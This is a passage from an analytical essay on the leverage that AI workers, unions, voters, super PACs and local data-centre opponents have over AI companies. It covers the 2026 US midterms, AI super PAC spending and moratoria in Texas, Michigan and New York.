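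The people who label training data and rate chatbots' answers see much of what models get wrong, so they have information the public could use. But they have little leverage, because most work for contractors that can replace them quickly. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated answers from Google's Gemini, had laid off more than 200 people during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. According to documents WIRED saw, GlobalLogic was also using the raters' work to train a system that could take over the rating. In Nairobi, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in 2023 to form a union. They had also worked through contractors, so they had to deal with an intermediary before they could reach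 those companies.

Security guards can disrupt an AI company more directly. On 2 September 2026, about 14,000 officers in California, including those who guard OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, authorised a strike (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). Their work matters more than usual at these offices because OpenAI and Anthropic have faced threats against their staff, and in April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. In late August, the contractor Allied Universal warned Anthropic of a possible strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco employees to work from home for two days. The guards' union said it knew of no such strike (Maxwell, *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*, 2026).

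Thousands of security guards walked out on 18 September. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) says they wanted a path to a minimum wage of $30 an hour and better benefits, and that their union was negotiating with 15 employers, including Allied Universal and Securitas. *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (Jones, 2026) also reports complaints about training and understaffing. The guards made no demand about AI, so their strike should not be counted as opposition to it.

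They would also struggle to use the same leverage to change an AI company's policies. If they refused to guard Anthropic until it changed how it trains Claude, the contractor could accuse them of a secondary boycott, something American courts have penalised dockworkers for. Closing the offices might not achieve much, because researchers can work from home and training runs continue in data centres elsewhere.

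### Alliances with other groups

Unions can make up for some of these weaknesses by working with organisations that have no workplace to bargain in. In spring 2026 a coalition of 40 groups sent Congress a letter on AI and work, and two more groups signed it later. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) contains the text and the list of signatories. They include the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and unions of teachers, public employees, shop workers and screenwriters, as well as civil rights groups, consumer organisations and churches. Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, also signed.

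The letter asks Congress to set a basic level of protection for workers nationwide and to make federal law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can go further. The second request opposes preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. If Congress passed a weak national law with broad preemption, the California unions could lose what they had just won.

The letter says the AI industry and its allies spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" in 2025 pressing Congress to stop state lawmaking, and failed several times. The spending fits Olson's account better than the failures do. One explanation is that blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, which helps a poorly funded coalition as long as it only has to defend existing laws. The coalition had less success with its own proposals, since the Senate, according to the letter, had yet to consider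 comprehensive AI legislation.

Political scientists have described other ways round Olson's problem. Jack Walker found in a 1983 study that many American citizens' groups had started and survived with money from foundations, governments and rich individuals, so they did not need every beneficiary to contribute. Such groups can speak for people who would never organise, though they may answer more to donors than to those people. James Q. Wilson observed that a diffuse public can defeat a concentrated industry when a campaigner uses a scandal to get the public's attention. For example, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused American carmakers of neglecting safety, and General Motors hired detectives to investigate him. The publicity helped Congress pass a motor vehicle safety law in 1966. However, the industry's lobbyists can still influence how officials apply the law after public attention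 fades.

The letter's demands were narrow enough to attract broad support. The signatories agree that employers need limits on how they use AI, but the letter does not ask Congress to regulate how developers train, test or release models. Safety groups gained allies with millions of members, but they endorsed a labour agenda that leaves out their main concern. No construction union signed in its own name, although the AFL-CIO includes several. That doesn't prove they disagreed with the letter, but the federation would surely have found it harder to support a demand to slow AI development.

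### The argument that leverage will disappear

Workers and citizens may also have limited time to organise. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Lovely argues that AI researchers are powerful because companies cannot yet train better models without them, but that they are trying to make themselves unnecessary. If they succeed, he tells them, "your leverage goes away first, then ours." He therefore thinks they should use their labour power now, especially while legislation is lacking.

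His history of DeepMind also shows that a promise may not last once it becomes inconvenient, even if the people who secured it were highly sought after and negotiated when they had the most leverage. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, the founders had a competing offer from Facebook and could insist on terms. Google agreed to bar military use of DeepMind's technology and to set up an independent ethics board to govern any human-level AI, but the board met only once, in 2015.

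Companies' own reports suggest that AI is quickly taking over research work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Also in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

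These figures need caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise work that Claude "leads". OpenAI also assessed itself, and it says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security pointed out in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) independently tested AI agents on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a limit on what agents can do, and companies have since released stronger models.

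Even partial automation could weaken a strike. Belfield argued that researchers have bargaining power because it is hard to keep a research programme going with a skeleton crew. A small group of managers and loyal staff could do more if each directed many AI agents. On OpenAI's figures, they would still have to intervene often in the agents' work, so a strike by most senior researchers would do serious damage at present. But a company could probably withstand a walkout by a few dozen junior engineers more easily than it could in 2018.

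*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, extends the argument to everyone. It observes that people influence their societies not only through votes and purchases but also because governments and companies need them. A state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and it has to consider their wishes partly because they could refuse. If AI systems did most of this work, a state could raise its revenue from AI companies and administer and defend itself with far fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil income and have less need of their citizens' consent to taxation. Competition would drive the change, since a company or country that kept people in these roles might fall behind one that did not. Elections could continue, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring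 the results, and people with little economic power would find it harder to make them comply.

This is a theoretical argument about a future in which AI can replace human labour almost completely, and oil states are an imperfect comparison. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong may survive a change in the source of the state's income. However, Norway still depends on its citizens' work in a way that a fully automated economy would not.

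Pensioners are another difficult case for the theory. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the groups politicians are most afraid to offend, because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from rules that working people also uphold, since workers expect to retire one day and soldiers and judges still carry out elected governments' decisions. If so, voters could keep much of their power after losing their economic leverage, as long as people still hold the posts in which they can refuse an unlawful order.

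Automation might even increase the leverage of the researchers who remain. When machines do most of a process, the rest of it depends on the few steps that still need a person, so losing that person does more damage. By Olson's reasoning, thirty indispensable people can also organise far more easily than three thousand. But the thirty would probably be senior staff with large shareholdings and close ties to management, and American labour law may class them as managers or supervisors. They would have more power to stop a project but might be less willing to use it. The public would also depend on a smaller and less varied group of insiders for warnings.

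Physical work is likely to last longer than writing or programming, so electricians and guards will probably keep their leverage longer. That leverage does little for public control of AI while construction unions want more data centres and guards are negotiating over their own pay.

Workers could protect themselves by turning the leverage they have now into laws, which still apply after a union has lost the power to strike. California's unions have done this for dismissals, and a later legislature would have to vote openly to remove the protection. Contracts offer less security because they expire. Hollywood's writers and actors cannot strike for better AI terms until 2030, and OpenAI hopes to have automated the work of an AI researcher by 2028.

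## Does public opinion reach AI companies through elections?

Workers who want a law that will last after they lose their leverage need legislators to pass it, and legislators depend on voters. An election can affect an AI company only by changing what politicians do about that company. On 3 November 2026, after a year of growing hostility to AI, Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats won both chambers, and several candidates lost after AI investors spent money to help them.

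### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

In October a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57 per cent of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42 per cent thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Respondents were almost evenly split on its effect on their own lives, with 50 per cent calling it good and 49 per cent bad. Nearly three-quarters saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction.

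The November exit poll found more pessimism. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would harm society more than help it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also says most voters expected more harm than good, but both reports rely on the same survey. The encyclopaedia entry *2026 United States elections* explains that NBC, CBS and four other news organisations shared a single poll by the firm SSRS. The October poll covered all adults and asked a slightly different question, which may explain the gap between 57 per cent and two-thirds.

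Most surveys cover AI in general or data centres, but one for CNBC came closer to the decisions that developers make. Between 14 and 18 October, pollsters asked 1,000 registered voters about pausing the development of advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports that 52 per cent wanted the pause, while 32 per cent preferred to continue so that the United States would not fall behind China. Respondents could support a pause without giving anything up, so the result does not show whether they would sacrifice anything else they want from a candidate to get it.

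### From an opinion to a vote

An opinion about AI changes someone's vote only if AI matters enough to them to outweigh other issues and they see a difference between the candidates. Political scientists call the importance voters attach to an issue its salience. Estimates of AI's salience in 2026 vary enormously depending on the question asked. The main estimates come from the exit poll (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), a September survey by Navigator Research (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026), and an NBC poll (cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all*, 2026).

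| Subject of the question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre in the voter's own community | Exit poll, November | 76% opposed |
| Data centres as a factor in the vote for Congress | Exit poll, November | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| AI as a policy priority | Navigator Research, September | 16% |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% chose AI data centres |

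The widely quoted figure of 56 per cent combines the "crucial" and "major" answers. CBS News describes the same result as "over half", but adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and about nine in ten did so for government corruption and for the cost of living, according to further exit-poll results from CBS News (2026). The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says the 56 per cent were answering about "AI and data centers", whereas CBS and Reason both describe the subject as AI data centres. If CBS and Reason are right, the figure does not show how many people voted on how companies train or test models.

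The reasons people give for opposing data centres support this narrower reading. In August survey researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills, while only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

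The 3 per cent figure, by contrast, probably understates concern about AI, because the question allowed only one answer. Reason argues that someone angry that a data centre had raised their electricity bill might have chosen the cost of living, and adds that nobody would have named data centres in 2024. Boudreau also found that the share naming AI as a priority had more than doubled since December, though from a low base.

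Voters were slower to see a difference between the parties. In a New York Times/Siena survey of 1,503 likely voters in early September, 61 per cent opposed "the construction of data centers to support artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that the same respondents trusted Republicans more than Democrats on the issue, by 42 per cent to 40. By mid-October CNBC's poll had Democrats ahead by 32 per cent to 24, although 27 per cent trusted neither party. After the election the advocacy group Climate Power released an exit poll giving Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power wants politicians to believe the issue wins elections, so its figure deserves less weight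 than the other two. Together the polls suggest Democrats gained ground on data centres during the autumn, but they used different samples and questions.

### Culpepper's "quiet politics"

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that an issue's salience to voters matters. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the rules are technical and voters rarely follow them. A politician who spent months mastering the subject would gain few votes. Legislators therefore tended to defer to company managers, who understood the rules and could afford to lobby, and the managers usually got what they wanted.

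Business loses this advantage when an issue holds the public's sustained attention, as executive pay sometimes does. Politicians can then win votes by opposing companies and have a reason to develop their own expertise. Culpepper thought managers owed their influence mainly to lobbying and legislators' deference, and much less to campaign donations. On his account, an industry that funds conspicuous election advertising may be giving up its best protection, public inattention.

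By August 2026, candidates in both parties were increasingly running advertisements against data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on such advertising. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but before the election he announced a halt to new data-centre permits. So public opinion moved at least one powerful politician before the vote. Abbott still lost to a Democrat, who had described the pause as "in name only".

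Most of the training and testing of AI models still gets little public attention. Many voters would like rules, but few could tell whether a safety threshold is strict or an auditor is independent. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics suggests that companies could lose the public argument over whether to pass a law and still win favorable definitions of the terms that decide what it requires.

Businesses can also win when an issue is salient. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen later argued that people who depend on a technology platform may side with it against regulators. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and they won one of the most visible campaigns in the state's history. AI companies could try something similar, since half of Americans say AI is good for them personally. Money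 also seems to have worked in November 2026, in a very visible contest over a proposed California tax on billionaires. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that opponents outspent supporters 250 to 1 and that the measure looked likely to fail.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns

A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stricter regulation.

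People who profit from AI funded both Leading the Future and Public First. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

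NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. Stan cites a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, from a tracker that covers only House and Senate seats. By either count, other donors spent far more. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company but gave mainly to Republican causes, spent more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million.

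### Alex Bores loses in New York

The two networks spent more on a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan than on any other race. One candidate, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that regulates frontier AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using federal filings, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of the networks' spending on primaries.

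Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose a candidate who opposed regulation. The side with less money won, so the result is hard to attribute to spending alone. Leading the Future could still claim to have beaten a prominent author of AI regulation, and other legislators may have taken that as a warning.

The victory also cost Leading the Future money. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI employees objected strongly. The employees could not stop an executive from spending his own money, yet they achieved more than Google employees did over military contracts that year. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

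### An upset in South Carolina

Donald Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 and chose Darline Graham as the Republican candidate for its Senate seat in 2026. Her Democratic opponent, the doctor Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and accusing her of caring more about the president's data centres than about living costs. In the last weeks of the campaign, as the seat began to look vulnerable, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), or $4.1 million by Bloomberg's count.

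Andrews won, and will be the first Democrat to represent the state in the Senate in more than two decades. The AI industry spent more on this race than on any other competitive race in the general election. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". He has an interest in saying so, and one race cannot prove it. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and on phone-free schools, in a year when Democrats won in many places they normally lose.

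### Why an 85 per cent win rate proves little

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85 per cent) had won at the time of Bloomberg's count, with two races still uncalled. Public First supported 17, of whom ten (59 per cent) won. The difference mostly reflects which candidates each group picked, rather than how much influence each group had.

A donor's influence on a race is how much its money changes the candidate's chance of winning. Suppose that, without the money, 42 of the 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the other six had even chances. They could then expect to win (42 × 0.95) + (6 × 0.5) = 42.9 races. On those invented but plausible odds, a group could spend $54 million, see 41 candidates win and have no effect. A group that raised an outsider's chances from 20 to 40 per cent would have made a real difference, even though that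 candidate would still usually lose.

Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The writer Molly White calls this the "back the winners" strategy. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), she explains that it raises a group's win rate and also buys or rewards loyalty. She found the same pattern in 2024, when 82 per cent of the candidates endorsed by a cryptocurrency advocacy group already had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning.

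White also reports that crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called in 2026. Most of the money on the losing side came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, so the result is little evidence about AI money. Nor does it prove that the spending was useless, since some of the losers might otherwise have lost by more. The super PACs did better in primaries, where fewer people vote. An election-night snapshot in White's *Election results* found that crypto and AI money had achieved its aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, though many of those candidates were probably favourites anyway.

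What politicians do after they take office is a better test of donors' influence than win rates, which don't show whether a donation secured a meeting or whether fear of being targeted as Bores was kept a legislator from proposing a bill. Some of the politicians who benefited have already disappointed their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House races, has called for "federal guardrails".

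### Did voters punish the AI industry?

Newsweek offers the most striking evidence that public opinion on AI affected the election. It rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87 per cent) who had lost by the morning after the election were boosters. But the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats is missing. If it was also close to 87 per cent, being a booster made no difference. Party is another complication, because Republicans in Congress were on average far friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and Republicans did very badly that year.

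In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote for a Democrat, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This is better evidence than Newsweek's count, but it is still a correlation. Some Democrats may have turned against data centres because Trump praised them, in which case party loyalty led to their opposition rather than resulting from it.

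Other findings count against the claim. In the exit poll, most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates. Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against the facilities, which left Democrats less to attack. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to try the message.

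The rival explanations are strong enough to account for a large Republican defeat without AI:

- The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm election since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002.
- Trump's approval stood at 38 per cent in early exit polls, lower than in his first term, when his party lost the House in 2018. About four in ten voters said they wanted their vote to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).
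- Voters named the economy as their most important issue, and more than twice as many said their finances had worsened as said they had improved.
- Most voters thought the decision to take military action against Iran was wrong, and those most worried about the price of petrol were the most likely to think so.

CBS News (2026) concluded that the election was "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". An analyst at the Amundi Investment Institute thought it looked more like a referendum on AI, but he offered no evidence comparable to the exit poll. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) notes that only about 6 per cent of Republicans voted for a Democrat, while many others stayed at home. The exit poll covered only people who voted, so it cannot explain why those Republicans stayed at home.

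These causes also overlap. For many voters, a data centre that raised their electricity bill was a cost-of-living issue, and its builder's tax breaks looked like corruption. Hostility to AI probably lost Republicans some votes by adding to anger they already faced. There is no good evidence that it decided control of Congress, and even in South Carolina it is impossible to separate the effect of Andrews's attacks on data centres from that of her attacks on high prices.

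The election could change how legislators treat AI companies if enough of them believe that AI swayed voters, even if they overestimate its effect. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, says AI and data centres helped turn voters away from her party.

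### What the new Congress can do

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so they can block any bill, including one that would displace state AI laws. Their new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

Passing a law will be much harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will have to win over some Republicans. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", can then veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out the 60-vote requirement two days after the election. A group that wants no new federal rules needs only enough senators to prevent a vote, so its spending on safe seats could help it block a bill.

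Democrats could attach AI provisions to spending or defence bills that Trump would find hard to veto. He could still refuse to sign, and party leaders would have to decide whether AI mattered enough to hold up a budget. The gap between the 56 per cent and the 3 per cent matters because a legislator who thinks voters merely dislike AI will give up such a provision sooner than one who thinks they will base their votes on it.

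Congress can investigate AI companies without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. Committees can summon executives to testify under oath and subpoena documents, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has promised many subpoenas. This could give elected representatives information about training runs, security failures and safety tests that companies now release as they choose. A committee cannot fine a developer or order it to pause, but a bad hearing can hurt the developer's reputation and make legislation more likely.

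A company might refuse to comply with a congressional subpoena. The House can refer the refusal for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which Trump controls, may decline to act. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply. It voted 96 to 0 to do so in March 2016, after the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, ignored a subpoena. A judge ordered him to comply that August.

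## What can local opposition and consumer boycotts stop?

A town can refuse to let an AI company build a data centre, which houses the computers that train and run AI models. A builder usually needs several public permissions. A local board decides whether the land may be used for industry. Utilities and their regulators control the grid connection and decide who pays for it. Water may need another approval, and a state or county often grants a tax break. Residents can speak at these bodies' hearings, sue them, and vote out many of the officials who run or appoint them. There is no such hearing when a company trains or releases a model.

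### Saline Township says no to OpenAI

In 2025, Related Digital asked to build a data center campus that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 2,277 people. Broadband Breakfast's *Michigan Township Opposition Fails to Stop OpenAI Data Center* (2026) reports that the planning commission and the township board both refused. The board voted against rezoning about 575 acres of farmland on 10 September, according to AI Directory.

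The refusal lasted five weeks. Related Digital and the landowners sued, alleging "exclusionary zoning", meaning the township had unlawfully shut out a legitimate use of land. On 15 October the two sides filed a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, and the project went ahead. Planet Detroit (2025) lists $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. The $14 million total is at most 0.2 per cent of the project's cost, which reports put at between $7 billion and $16 billion. A township that small would have struggled to pay for a long court case, which may be why it settled.

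Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby, tried to reopen the settlement, alleging that the township had not voted on it in public. A county judge refused to let her join the case, according to Planet Detroit, and she and other residents filed a separate complaint in January 2026. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, challenged the electricity supply. The campus will draw more than a gigawatt, about a quarter of the local utility's current peak capacity. The utility said other customers' rates would not rise, but Nessel argued that it had redacted the contracts too heavily to prove this. Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reports that major construction was under way by April despite the litigation. In June the governor joined the companies to celebrate the project, and they announced another $10 million for a local recreation centre, according to Oracle (2026).

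### Counting the opposition

Most national figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs that tracks protest groups and disputed projects. Its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* counted 188 groups. Fortune (2026) reports 396 by the end of that year and 833 three months later. Growth then nearly stopped, as TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 843 groups for the second quarter of 2026, in every state except Hawaii.

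Data Center Watch also adds up the projects that opponents have blocked or delayed, in its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026* (2026). Three other organisations count moratoria (temporary bans on new data centres). The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, keeps a tracker described in Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*. The newsletter Interconnected built a public dashboard with help from Claude. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction, checked moratoria against individual projects.

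| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, 2025 | At least $156 billion, where builders disclosed a value |
| Data Center Watch | The same, January to March 2026 | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | The same, April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| National League of Cities | Local governments that tried or adopted a ban or moratorium | At least 76, from an incomplete list |
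| Interconnected | Moratoria in force | 55 in April 2026, later 183 |
| SemiAnalysis | Local moratoria, October 2026 | More than 300 |

The dollar totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, so they overstate what opponents have stopped for good. The moratorium counts differ because the lists cover different dates and places, but local bans clearly multiplied during 2026. Voters also favoured tighter control in 46 of 47 local ballot measures counted by the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

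Many moratoria cover places where nobody had asked to build. Boise, Idaho, adopted one in November without having received any applications for a very large data centre (Greenwood). Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that runs through 2031, though no specific project had prompted it (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). The first statewide pause came in New York, which had hardly any large data centres (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July stopped the state from reviewing incomplete permit applications for sites of 50 megawatts or more (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*). Her office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit (Jones Day, *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

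### What Texas paused

Texas matters far more to the industry than New York. Its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered two pauses before losing his seat in November. On 3 August he told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), requests then totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 per cent came from data centres. ERCOT suspended its first group study of large projects and stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data-centre permits until the audit was complete.

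The grid pause probably did not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generate all their own power and never connect to its grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) stresses that the pause was not a moratorium on development, so a builder could keep working on a site while waiting for a connection. ERCOT did not ask to postpone its April 2027 deadline for the group study's results.

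The permit pause could cover some self-powered sites, because gas generators need air-pollution permits. But in October two campaign groups noticed that the agency was still approving some construction permits, and the agency had to shut down its automated filing system to stop this, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The agency began issuing permits again in mid-November. One of the first went to SpaceX, which owns xAI, for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause appeared to continue, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT must report its findings by 10 December, and the utility regulator plans to discuss them a week later. Gina Hinojosa, who takes over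 as governor in January, has promised a new permit pause until legislators pass stricter rules.

The audit came closer to accountability than either pause. Builders had to disclose who owned each project, what tax breaks it expected, how much water and power it would use and how it would limit noise. A project that failed to comply could lose its grid connection. By early November, 93 per cent of 465 projects had answered. But the state resumed issuing permits before residents could see the findings.

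### What opponents win

In October 2026 residents of Loudoun County, Virginia, got an Amazon data-centre project cancelled. Amazon, which supplies computing power to Anthropic, had paid $427 million for a former university campus and planned four buildings there. After widespread opposition and a disagreement with the county over what the zoning allowed, it promised never to build data centres on the land. It also agreed to donate 25 acres and pay $5 million into a housing fund, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Loudoun was in a much stronger position than Saline Township. It already had about 233 data-centre buildings, which supplied roughly 39 per cent of its budget, and Amazon had good reason not to sue a county where it had invested more than $63 billion.

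Smaller governments often back down under legal pressure. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium on data centers after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no authority to impose one (KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026)). Builders have also challenged moratoria in court, and several places have since withdrawn or replaced theirs, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

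Opponents have had wider success in changing who pays for data centres. In June Abbott ordered the Texas regulator to make data centres pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026)). Arizona paused new sales-tax breaks for data centres for three years, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). From January 2027 Virginia will require customers to commit to 14 years of grid capacity and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Rystad Energy expects rules like these to have a more lasting effect than moratoria, mainly on speculative projects (*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026)). The rules help protect households from paying for a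 data centre that never opens, but they may also favour the richest technology companies, which can post the collateral most easily.

### Does a blocked site slow an AI company?

SemiAnalysis found that builders had planned about 21 gigawatts of data centres in areas with moratoria, and that the moratoria would probably delay only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. It expected 38 gigawatts to open across the country in 2027. Most moratoria would not delay a project because they did not cover its site, stopped a permit the builder did not need, or would expire before they could affect it. These figures exclude a new pause on permits in Texas, lasting until September 2027, which Rystad Energy estimates would delay about 3 gigawatts out of the 121 it expects nationwide between 2027 and 2030.

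Both firms sell forecasts to the industry and its investors, but their reasoning is easy to follow. About half the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof, so a ban on new permits comes too late to stop it. Slow construction will delay nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects in those years, far more than the pauses will. The Week's *Data centers* also lists shortages of workers and gas turbines as causes of delay. The popular claim that half of 2026's new capacity would be cancelled or delayed had little to do with residents. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace it to an article about Chinese electrical parts.

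Local bans may move construction elsewhere rather than stop it. Two Republican legislators made this argument against moratoria in North Carolina: "If we don’t build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else" (Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*). They are probably right about a single town, since a company can train a model hundreds of miles from its users. But it is hard to prove where a particular project would otherwise have gone. If many states tightened their rules at once, builders would have fewer places to go.

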